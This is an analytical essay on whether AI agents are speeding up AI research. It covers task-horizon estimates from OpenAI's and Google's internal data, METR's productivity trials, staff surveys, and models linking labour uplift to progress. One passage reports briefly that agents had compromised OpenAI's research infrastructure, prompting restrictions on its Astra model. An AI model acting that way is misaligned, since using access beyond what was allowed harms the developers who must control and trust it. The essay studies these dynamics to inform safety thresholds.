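We can roughly estimate the task horizon on delegated work from OpenAI's two length bands by assuming that every task has the length at its band's geometric midpoint, 2.8 or 5.7 hours, and drawing METR's logistic curve through the two success rates. In October, the log-odds of success were −0.16 in the shorter band and −0.62 in the longer one, a fall of 0.46 over one doubling of length. At that slope, the log-odds reach zero, which is a 50% success rate, about a third of a doubling below 2.8 hours. This gives a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours. The same calculation for March gives 51 minutes.

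| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.6 hours | 5.7 hours | 3.8 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5.0 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% horizon on OpenAI's own work in October 2026 was about the same as GPT-5's on METR's first suite 14 months earlier. It doubled in about five months, compared with the 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues found across METR's suites.

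The doubling time depends heavily on the success rate because the curve flattened between March and October. Agents improved more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, and extending the flatter curve to 80% success gives very short task lengths. The bottom row is therefore sensitive to small changes in the data. If agents had succeeded at 32% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have risen to 28 minutes and its doubling time would have been six months. As with Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's tasks, a change at one end of the curve moves the other end the wrong way. Success rates on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes would be much better evidence for an 80% horizon than estimates from these two bands.

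### Experiments, code and overall speed

A higher success rate matters for a research-acceleration threshold only if it speeds up research. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. The rise coincided with greater use of Codex, its coding agent, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown significantly.

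A count of experiments also doesn't measure how much each one matters. The August record came while OpenAI was restricting work on Astra, its most capable model. The company had found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and then that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. In the week after OpenAI added restrictions on 7 August, the computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, and about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. An experiment on a weaker model counts as much as one on Astra, though it may contribute less to the next frontier model.

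Agent activity grew faster still. In mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for each human workday. The Rundown AI reports that by October these figures were $2,400 and 5.7. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers used as much as $23,000 a day. These figures measure how much work agents attempt, including work that makes no progress.

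Several OpenAI teams had held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal support channels also declined, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel to which the questions had moved. This suggests that agents have removed a real but fairly narrow bottleneck. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of the agents' output in August.

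OpenAI concluded that agents were "meaningfully accelerating research progress", but that the overall pace probably wouldn't rise as fast as its measures of code and experiments. As agents take over some steps, the steps they can't do take up more of researchers' effort, and computing power may become a tighter limit. In November, OpenAI added a third measure of output alongside code and experiments, its own version of Epoch AI's capability index. Of the three, the index is the closest to the progress that developers' thresholds refer to.

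The November post also includes a survey of 101 people. The median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If that is an even trade, six people with agents are worth ten without, a labour uplift of about 1.7. These answers are guesses about a hypothetical choice, and even a true labour uplift of 1.7 would increase overall progress by less than that.

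In interviews, researchers asked about a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra credited them to humans. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own advantage over AI in ideas would last.

OpenAI's pretraining data show why the cause is hard to establish. On 24 November, METR published an analysis of OpenAI's figures for perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and found that improvement had sped up from around March 2026. *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread (gw, 2026), offers an explanation that doesn't require AI to have sped up research. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research to a model known as Spud, scaling up quickly on computing power it already had. gw doesn't claim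 to know this is right, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat. If it is right, a better base model could also account for some of the rise in success on delegated tasks that OpenAI measured from March.

### Google's assessment

Google reached a more cautious conclusion about its own research. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, finds that AI research and development has not accelerated significantly end to end, but that some components are becoming automated, with humans still involved. On that assessment, Google's models had not met its acceleration level 1.

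Google has also released data on how its models perform on internal work, which the author Ramez Naam compared with OpenAI's. By Naam's figures, the 80% horizon was about 9 minutes at Google and 12 minutes at OpenAI. Despite these similar horizons, one company reported meaningful acceleration and the other reported no significant end-to-end acceleration, so the horizon on delegated work didn't determine what they reported. They may have set different standards for what counts as acceleration.

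### Naam's comparison with METR's horizons

Naam argues that the most influential charts of AI progress badly overstate what AI can do in real work. At 80% success, horizons predicted from those charts are tens or hundreds of times as long as the two companies' internal horizons. The first prediction converts the ECI scores of the companies' own models into METR horizons, the second does the same for the best model from any developer on 1 September, and the third uses the curve in *AI 2027*. The last column of the table below multiplies Naam's ratios by the internal horizons of 12 and 9 minutes.

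| Basis of the prediction | Ratio to OpenAI's horizon | Ratio to Google's horizon | Predicted 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, same models | 33 | 41 | 6.6 and 6.2 hours |
| *AI 2027* curve | 111 | 114 | 22 and 17 hours |
| ECI, best model on 1 September | 133 | 177 | 26.7 hours |

Dividing 26.7 hours by 133 gives the 12 minutes for OpenAI. The two success rates from November gave a similar figure of 16 minutes. Using 16 minutes would lower the ratio from 33 to 24, which hardly changes the argument.

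The conversion from the index also holds up reasonably well for the companies' own models. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At TH1.1's doubling time of 4.3 months, horizons double 2.8 times a year, so one doubling corresponds to about five points. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 25 points, while Epoch's 90% interval for o3 is only about three points wide. An imprecise index score could therefore change the predicted horizon by perhaps a quarter, which is far too little to close the gap.

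METR's new suite provides a separate check on the index. If GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is about 40 hours, and its 80% horizon is a fifth to a seventh as long, as for other recent models, then its 80% horizon is roughly 6 to 8 hours. This is close to the 6.6 hours the index predicts for OpenAI.

The 26.7-hour figure for the best model from any developer is much less certain. The earlier conversion from Anthropic's index put Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 5.5 hours in April. Reaching 26.7 hours by September would take a doubling about every two months, and METR has not measured an 80% horizon close to that long. The ratios of 33 and 41 are more reliable.

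They also depend on using an 80% success rate. At 50%, the time horizon is about 40 hours on METR's tasks and 2.2 hours on OpenAI's, a ratio of 18.

### Whose hours, and which tasks

Some of the remaining gap may come from using different people's times to measure task length. In METR's first study, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. OpenAI's September post refers to "the estimated time a human would take", which could mean either group. If its classifier estimated times for OpenAI's own researchers, a task in the two-to-four-hour band might take one of METR's contractors 10 hours or more. The difference is probably smaller on long tasks, but it could plausibly account for a factor of five in the gap.

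Naam discusses three objections from critics: the ECI might not be the ideal measure, Anthropic might be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, and some tasks in the companies' data may be impossible. The figures above largely answer the first objection. The second applies to the ratios of 133 and 177, which compare the best model anywhere with what OpenAI's and Google's staff achieved with other models. Comparing the predicted and actual horizons of each company's own models avoids that problem, and the predictions are still at least 33 times longer. A lead would not explain the gap at Anthropic itself either. The best model's predicted horizon is 26.7 hours, four times that of OpenAI's models. If that whole advantage carried over to real work, Anthropic's internal 80% horizon would be about 48 minutes, still 33 times shorter than predicted.

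Impossible tasks are a stronger objection. Researchers will sometimes ask an agent to fix a fault that isn't in the code, or to make an idea work that can't. METR tries to remove such tasks from its suites, but a log of real requests includes them. If a share q of requests is impossible, the success rate at human time t is

observed success = (1 − q) × p(t)

where p(t) is the agent's success rate on the tasks that can be done. To be seen succeeding 80% of the time when 10% of tasks are impossible, the agent has to complete 89% of the rest. With the typical slope of METR's curves, the effect on the measured horizon is as follows.

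| Share of impossible tasks | 50% horizon is too short by a factor of | 80% horizon is too short by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 15% | 1.5 | 5 |
| 19% | 1.7 | 32 |

If 20% of tasks were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon. An impossible share of 19% could therefore produce nearly all of Naam's gap for OpenAI, while a share of 10% would leave most of it unexplained. A share of 15%, together with human times that differ fivefold, would account for a factor of 25. Nobody outside the companies knows the real share. The companies could estimate it from success rates on tasks of a minute or two, where a capable agent should fail at little except the impossible ones.

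None of this shows that an AI with a long benchmark horizon can be left alone with real work of the same length. Naam is right that automatically scored benchmarks favour clearly defined tasks, and credits METR with trying to correct this. Impossible requests alone are unlikely to explain the agents' 25% success rate on inference code. But a benchmark horizon that is 33 times too long for a company's work can still have the right doubling time if that factor stays constant.

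### Whether the gap is growing

Naam finds that the gap doesn't stay constant. From June to October, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's trend would predict. The March and October figures at both success rates also suggest that the gap widened. Over those seven months, a doubling time of 3.6 months would multiply the horizon by 3.8. OpenAI's 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6, so the gap grew by about half. At 80% it would have tripled, though this estimate relies on the fragile figures above.

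Changes in what researchers delegate could have produced some of this. OpenAI found that its staff increasingly handed over higher-level and longer tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of Codex users by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found the same outside the company. During the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who had made at least one request estimated to take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Sorting tasks by length corrects for longer requests but not for vaguer ones. If a three-hour request in March was to write a specified script, and one in October was to find out why a model had stopped improving, the change in success rate would understate how much the agents had improved.

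The mix can also shift towards easier work. Monitoring training runs, the task at which agents succeed most often, was one of the uses that grew notably between January and August. If researchers delegated only monitoring (79% success) and inference code (25%), an increase in monitoring from 20% to 60% of the tasks would raise overall success from 36% to 57% without any improvement in the agents. The Rundown AI's account of the November results includes the caveat that better choices about what to delegate could explain part of the rise. Because the two effects work in opposite directions, neither the 5.0-month doubling time nor Naam's growing gap is firmly established.

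### Delegated work as a basis for a threshold

Data on delegated work have advantages over METR's suites. They come from the research whose speed a threshold concerns, and the supply of long tasks grows as researchers delegate more work. They are also quick to produce. OpenAI published its October success rates on 18 November, whereas METR needed most of a year to replace a suite that the best models had nearly saturated.

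A company could calculate how fast the horizon on research work delegated to AI agents is doubling now, but it would have no reference rate to compare that with. OpenAI's median researcher used coding agents only modestly even at the start of 2026, so there was little delegated work to measure in the earlier periods that Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds use as references. The earliest possible reference period is 2026, when AI may already have been speeding up research.

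A changing task mix is easier to handle. A company could save a random sample of the tasks its researchers delegated in March, along with the code as it stood then, and give them to each new model. This would measure improvement on fixed work, but the sample would become a benchmark, so models might be trained on it or saturate it. Comparing the results with success on newly delegated tasks would show how much the mix had changed.

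Access is the larger obstacle, because only the company can see the requests, and it chooses the classifier, the length estimates and the definition of success. Companies also measure different things. The Rundown AI notes that Anthropic measures the share of its research work that Claude leads, which rose from below 1% in February to 26% six months later. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude supplied some of the ratings. Nobody can convert that share into a task horizon or compare it with OpenAI's 46%. Naam calls Anthropic's reticence irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress.

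OpenAI supports a legal requirement that it and other developers publicly track how much AI is improving AI. For delegated work, this requirement would be of little use unless developers used common definitions and an outside auditor could rescore a random sample of tasks and pay people to time some of them.

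## From longer tasks to faster research: productivity trials and speed-up models

OpenAI's data measure how much delegated work its agents finish, but not how much sooner its researchers make discoveries. Horizon growth tracks research speed only if agents that can do longer tasks make people faster, faster people make more discoveries, and more discoveries speed up AI progress. Usually only part of the gain at each step carries over to the next.

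### A one-hour horizon and slower developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran from February to June 2025 to test whether AI made people faster. The 16 open-source developers in the trial had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed real bug fixes and new features they wanted to work on, and a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each of the 246 tasks. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

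Earlier field studies counted lines of code or code submissions and found gains of 14% to 51%. Those counts can rise without anyone working faster, because AI may write longer code and developers may split one job into several submissions. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by defining each task before randomly assigning it to a condition and measuring how long it took.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had forecast that AI would cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had expected cuts of nearly 40%.

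Screen recordings showed that developers using AI spent less time writing code and looking things up, but more time writing prompts, waiting for the AI and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon was 59 minutes, while the tasks took two hours on average. The real gap was probably larger, because METR measures horizons by how long tasks take outsiders, who had needed 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on METR's own code. At that ratio, two hours of a maintainer's work would correspond to 10 to 36 hours on METR's scale. Given the typical slope of METR's curves, a model with a 59-minute horizon would succeed at 12% of ten-hour tasks and 4% of 36-hour tasks.

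The model's horizon therefore gave little reason to expect a large speed-up. But it doesn't explain the slowdown, because the developers could ignore the AI whenever it wasn't useful. They used it partly because they overestimated how much it helped.

The models tested were far weaker than those of 2026, so the result is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of AI's usefulness. The gap between what participants believed and what was measured still matters, because most later evidence about research speed comes from people estimating their own gains.

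### A trial that developers avoided

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI had cut the returning developers' task times by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. It reported a 4% cut for the new developers, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase.

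METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. More developers now refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off others. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting jobs that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent was running, so they struggled to say how long each task had taken.

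A trial can miss a large gain if even a few tasks are left out. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks on which AI saves no time and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. AI reduces the total from 40 hours to 22, a speed-up of 1.8 times. If the developer withholds the long task, the trial would show no effect.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) looked for signs of such gains in the tasks that developers did submit. The speed-up was 6% overall, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who gained most. These figures can't put an upper limit on the true effect, because developers withheld tasks on which they expected unusually large gains, and those tasks may not resemble the submitted ones.

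The best models available during the second trial, GPT-5 and later Claude Opus 4.5, had horizons about two to five times as long as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. With AI, the returning developers worked at 0.84 times their normal speed in the first trial and 1.22 times in the second, a gain of about 45%.

The improvement is in the expected direction, and METR concluded that recent models cause "material acceleration". But the confidence intervals of the two trials overlap, and the size of the bias in the second is unknown. We therefore can't use the trials to derive a rate for converting task horizons into working speed.

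### How much faster people say they are

Surveys don't require persuading people to work without AI, but respondents can again misjudge their own speed. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial.

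Between those two Marches, the longest horizon METR had measured rose about twelvefold, from 59 minutes to about 12 hours, or 3.6 doublings. The reported value of work rose by about half, so each doubling of the horizon went with a gain of about 13%. The respondents may have overestimated how much AI helped them in 2025. If it actually multiplied their output by 0.84, as in the first trial, the gain would be 27% per doubling. By either estimate, horizons grew far faster than productivity.

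Anthropic employees report much larger gains. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without any AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

| Period | Model and 50% horizon | Evidence | Output compared with no AI |
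|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 59 minutes | METR's first trial | 0.84 times |
| From August 2025 | GPT-5, 2.3 hours; Opus 4.5, about 5 hours | METR's second trial, new developers | 1.04 times |
| From August 2025 | GPT-5, 2.3 hours; Opus 4.5, about 5 hours | METR's second trial, returning developers | 1.22 times |
| March 2026 | Opus 4.6, about 12 hours | METR's survey | 2 times |
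| March 2026 | Mythos Preview, at least 16 hours | Anthropic's staff poll | 4 times |

The table makes the link between task horizons and productivity look steadier than it is, because the first three rows are measurements and the last two are opinions. The rows also cover different people doing different work.

METR had already criticised Anthropic for relying on an earlier, smaller survey, in which 16 employees assessed Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, examines the survey's question about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest probability employees could choose was "less than 50%", which can't support a claim that the risk is very low. Employees could also see from the title and introduction that Anthropic would use the survey to rule a capability in or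 out.

Five of the 16 participants at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic asked those five to clarify their responses but did not contact the other 11, which could have biased the result downwards. One of the five never directly answered the question, although Anthropic reported that no participant thought Opus 4.6 met the threshold. METR agreed that the model posed very little risk from automated research, but it relied on outside evidence.

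Not all of these criticisms apply to the later poll of 130 people, which was larger and asked about output, but METR's doubt that people can judge AI's effect on their own work does. The direction of the bias is harder to guess, because employees could understate what AI can do if they want to rule out a dangerous capability, or overstate it if they are enthusiastic about the tools.

The wording of the question matters as much as honesty. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* distinguishes several meanings of "four times as productive":

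- Employees would need to work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking, to do as well without AI. This is labour uplift.
- The company would need four times as many employees without AI. This is a smaller gain, because extra people are less useful than the same people working faster.
- Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. This can greatly exaggerate the gain if people do work that they would otherwise have skipped.

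An example from Anthropic shows how much the last meaning can differ from the first. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would probably never have spent four years of an engineer's time on those errors, so the fixes were worth much less to it than four years of an engineer's usual work.

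Redwood thought a labour uplift of 4 very unlikely in April. Its own informed but rough guess was 1.55, or 1.75 for engineering alone. It also suspected that Anthropic employees who had thought carefully about the question would answer closer to 1.5 than to 4. The difference between 1.55 and 4 is large enough to change how much AI progress one should expect.

Records of actual work might narrow the gap, though METR's first attempt produced a wide range of estimates. METR (2026) used an AI judge to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the tasks in 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff. The estimated times were between 1.5 and 13 times as long as the staff actually spent. The transcripts cover only tasks on which people chose to use AI, so METR treats these ratios as a soft upper limit on true uplift.

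### Eight times as much code

Anthropic also tracks merged code, a measure that doesn't depend on opinions. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. The real gain is harder to estimate because code is only part of research.

A researcher might spend 20 hours a week coding and 20 on other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. If AI makes coding eight times as fast, the same work takes 2.5 + 20 = 22.5 hours, a speed-up of 1.8. Instant coding would raise the speed-up only to 2. If AI makes coding eight times as fast and the other work 1.3 times as fast, the total falls to 17.9 hours and the speed-up rises to 2.2. A modest gain on the other work, now the bottleneck, therefore raises the speed-up more than any further gain on coding could.

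But this researcher wouldn't produce eight times as much code. If every experiment needs fixed amounts of code and thought, doubling the number of experiments only doubles the code. An eightfold rise means either that extra code can partly make up for limited time on other work, or that much of the extra code contributes little.

Kwa (2026), the first author of METR's original horizon study, used the eightfold rise to estimate labour uplift in a July note. A standard economic model, called Cobb-Douglas, gives

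U = M^β

where U is the uplift, M is the increase in code output and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is √8, or 2.83. The model assumes that AI doesn't speed up any other work and that researchers divide their time in the way that makes the most research progress.

Kwa then varied how easily extra code can replace other work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is zero when each input is a strict bottleneck and rises as substitution gets easier. The Cobb-Douglas model has a σ of 1.

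| σ | Coding speed-up needed for eight times the code | Share of time then spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift barely changes because two effects nearly cancel. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers write eight times as much code only when coding has become extremely fast, which frees a lot of time for other tasks. If it is a good substitute, a much smaller speed-up is enough. Kwa considers the 0.3 row implausible because it would mean Anthropic's researchers spend almost no time coding.

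All four rows treat every line of code as equally valuable, so the small range doesn't make the estimate reliable. AI might speed up unimportant code more than important code, and under that assumption Kwa gets uplifts between 2.33 and 2.66. AI also tends to write more lines for the same function. Among ten developers in METR's first trial, finished work contained between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code when they could use AI. A factor of 1.83 would reduce Anthropic's eightfold rise to 4.4-fold and the uplift to about 2.

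Code that nobody needed would lower the uplift estimate further. For example, METR's staff have used AI to chart the dependencies within a project and to redo an entire statistical analysis as a single check. If AI's code is 1.5 times as long as necessary and half of it is almost worthless, an eightfold increase in code amounts to a 2.7-fold increase in useful code, and the uplift is 1.6, very close to Redwood's guess in April.

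Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5, though others at METR disagree. The argument makes an uplift well above 1 likely, since several large corrections would have to combine to remove the gain, but it can't be used to reliably distinguish an uplift of 1.6 from one of 2.8. Anthropic could improve the estimate by measuring how its researchers divide their time and how much of the new code they use.

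Anthropic's own research suggests that people are becoming the bottleneck. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, and many employees now build tools to monitor agents instead. Longer task horizons would help if they made agents' work more dependable, but agents that produce more work to check could still be limited by the time people have to check it.

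### From faster researchers to faster progress

METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. Cotra estimated that if AI had caused this, the company's researchers would have to be about ten times faster.

Cotra's calculation treats AI capability as the product of training compute and "compute multipliers", which are better algorithms that get more out of the same chips. On a logarithmic scale, progress is then the sum of two growth rates, *a* for algorithms and *c* for training compute. If *c* stays the same, doubling the total means raising *a* to 2*a* + *c*, so algorithms have to improve faster by a factor of

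2 + c/a

If algorithms account for two thirds of normal progress, *c/a* is 0.5 and the factor is 2.5. If they account for half, the factor is 3. Cotra estimates a factor of 2.5 to 3 but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, so the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour uplift. Speeding up progress by a factor of 2 to 3 therefore requires a labour uplift of 4 to 9.

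The last adjustment allows for easy discoveries running out sooner when research goes faster. Previously, hiring and growth in computing power offset the rising difficulty of new discoveries. At double the pace, difficulty rises faster, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain that pace. Cotra guesses that the uplift needed after several months of this is about 10, but says it could be substantially more or less.

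The equal weighting of labour and experiments affects the answer most. Redwood uses a weight of 0.55 for labour and considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table shows the labour uplift needed under each weight, without accounting for easy discoveries running out.

| Weight on labour | Algorithms improve 2 times as fast | 2.5 times as fast | 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
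| 0.55 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 21 | 39 |

AI researchers' views favour a low weight on labour. In the interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, most named the running time of experiments as the main constraint, and one said that experiments were already waiting for computing power. If the weight were 0.3, doubling progress would require researchers to work 10 to 39 times as fast. Such a speed-up is hard to believe, so a low weight would also be a reason to doubt that AI alone caused the doubling at Anthropic.

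Cotra points out that Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 from internal models, which is close to the calculated 10. This agreement only weakly supports the calculation, because self-reports can be too high. Developers in METR's first trial overestimated their speed with AI by about half, and if Anthropic's staff did the same, their 12 would fall to 8. More importantly, Cotra starts the calculation by assuming that AI caused most of the speed-up, so the result can't be independent evidence that it did.

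Earlier estimates were much lower. With algorithms providing two thirds of progress, Redwood's model is

progress = ⅔ × U^0.55 + ⅓

Its guess of 1.55 for labour uplift implies that progress is 1.2 times as fast as it would be without AI, and Kwa's figure of 2.5 implies 1.4 times as fast. Mowshowitz reports that Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026. Either uplift at Anthropic rose very quickly between the spring and October, or the earlier estimates were too low, or other causes contributed more to the doubling than METR thought.

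The model also casts doubt on Anthropic's claim in April that staff would need roughly ten times their reported uplift to double progress. Staff reported an uplift of 4, and with Redwood's numbers an uplift of 40 would make progress 5.4 times as fast. Anthropic may have meant that its survey answers didn't measure true uplift. If the tenfold figure does refer to true uplift, Anthropic's warning threshold would come far too late under Redwood's model.

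The same formula can translate METR's threshold of a tenfold speed-up in researchers into a doubling time. With Redwood's preferred weight, an uplift of 10 would make progress 2.7 times as fast, shortening the seven-month doubling time to 2.6 months. With a weight of 0.3, progress would be 1.7 times as fast and the doubling time 4.2 months. With a weight of 0.7, progress would be 3.7 times as fast and the doubling time 1.9 months. If AI had caused the whole change, METR's November figure of 3.6 months would be past the tenfold mark with the lowest weight but well short of it with the other two. A regulator would therefore have to settle how much labour matters before using a doubling time for this threshold.

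### A constant uplift with a fading effect

Another difficulty is that diminishing returns can lengthen the doubling time again even while AI helps researchers just as much. Suppose research effort normally has to double every year to keep algorithmic progress steady. AI then multiplies effort by 2.5 once, after which effort keeps growing at its usual rate. Algorithms at first improve 2.5 times as fast, but the easier discoveries run out sooner, and after a year progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before the boost.

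If algorithms provide two thirds of progress, overall progress slows from twice the old pace to 1.3 times. A doubling time of 4.3 months would shrink to 2.2 months and then lengthen to 3.3. This would no longer meet a threshold based on doubling time, but a threshold based on labour uplift would still be met because researchers would still be more than five times as fast as without AI.

Agents would probably keep improving during that year, which would offset some of the decline. The productivity evidence gives a rough idea of how strong this feedback is. If each doubling of the horizon raises output by 13% to 27%, Redwood's model implies that each doubling speeds up progress by about 5% to 10%. At that rate, the pace of progress would take roughly two to four years to double, even without diminishing returns. The doubling at Anthropic happened faster, so either its researchers gain far more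 from each doubling of the horizon than the people in METR's surveys and trials, or something besides longer horizons has made AI more useful to them.

### Why a shorter doubling time comes late

Models with longer task horizons make more useful agents, which can speed up researchers. Faster research then produces better models with even longer horizons. METR's trend line combines both effects.

Faster research shortens the doubling time only after several delays. Researchers have to learn to use the new agents, turn their discoveries into a new model and train it. METR then has to measure that model and several more before it can establish a new slope. If this takes ten months and progress is twice as fast throughout, horizons that used to double every 4.3 months will have grown 25-fold instead of 5-fold before the change is clear.

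By then, the agents that produced the change are also out of date. In April, Anthropic cited this as a reason not to attribute the bend at Mythos Preview to that model. Redwood considers the reasoning backwards because, if weaker models had already sped up research a great deal, a stronger one should speed it up more, and the current uplift would be higher than the trend suggests.

If a temporary expansion of reinforcement learning shortens the doubling time instead, as *METR Time Horizons* suggests, horizons lengthen before any research speeds up. Shortening the doubling time from 4.3 to 3.6 months adds about half a doubling a year, which by the estimates above would raise output by only 7% to 14%. A doubling time of 3.6 months could therefore mean that research has already sped up a lot, or that it will speed up slightly later.

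The order of events would help tell these apart. If AI is driving the change, labour uplift should rise first, followed by faster algorithmic progress and then by faster growth in task horizons. If horizons grow faster while researchers' output stays on its previous trend, something other than AI is probably the cause. Companies would need to record these measures monthly, since the stages may be only a few months apart.

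Algorithmic efficiency, the amount of computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance, would be especially informative. A company can lengthen its models' horizons by buying more chips for training, without improving this figure. METR recommended in its May review that Anthropic track algorithmic efficiency and spending on research inputs as earlier indicators of acceleration. These indicators would rule out larger training runs as the cause, but human researchers can also discover better algorithms, so hiring more of them or running more experiments would have the same effect as AI help. Separating those causes requires records of headcount and experiment compute, like those METR examined at Anthropic, and evidence about where the important ideas came from.

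An experiment could measure AI's contribution more directly. METR has proposed short, intensive trials with higher pay, as well as trials that assign developers, rather than tasks, to work with or without AI. At a leading AI company, few researchers would now agree to work without it. But the company could give a new internal model to a random half of its research teams a month before the rest, then compare how far each group advanced on goals set beforehand. Nobody would have to give up AI. This would measure only the gain over the previous model, and a month may be too short for important discoveries. Repeating the trial with every new model would show whether each one sped up research more than the last, without waiting for the next generation of models to change the trend.
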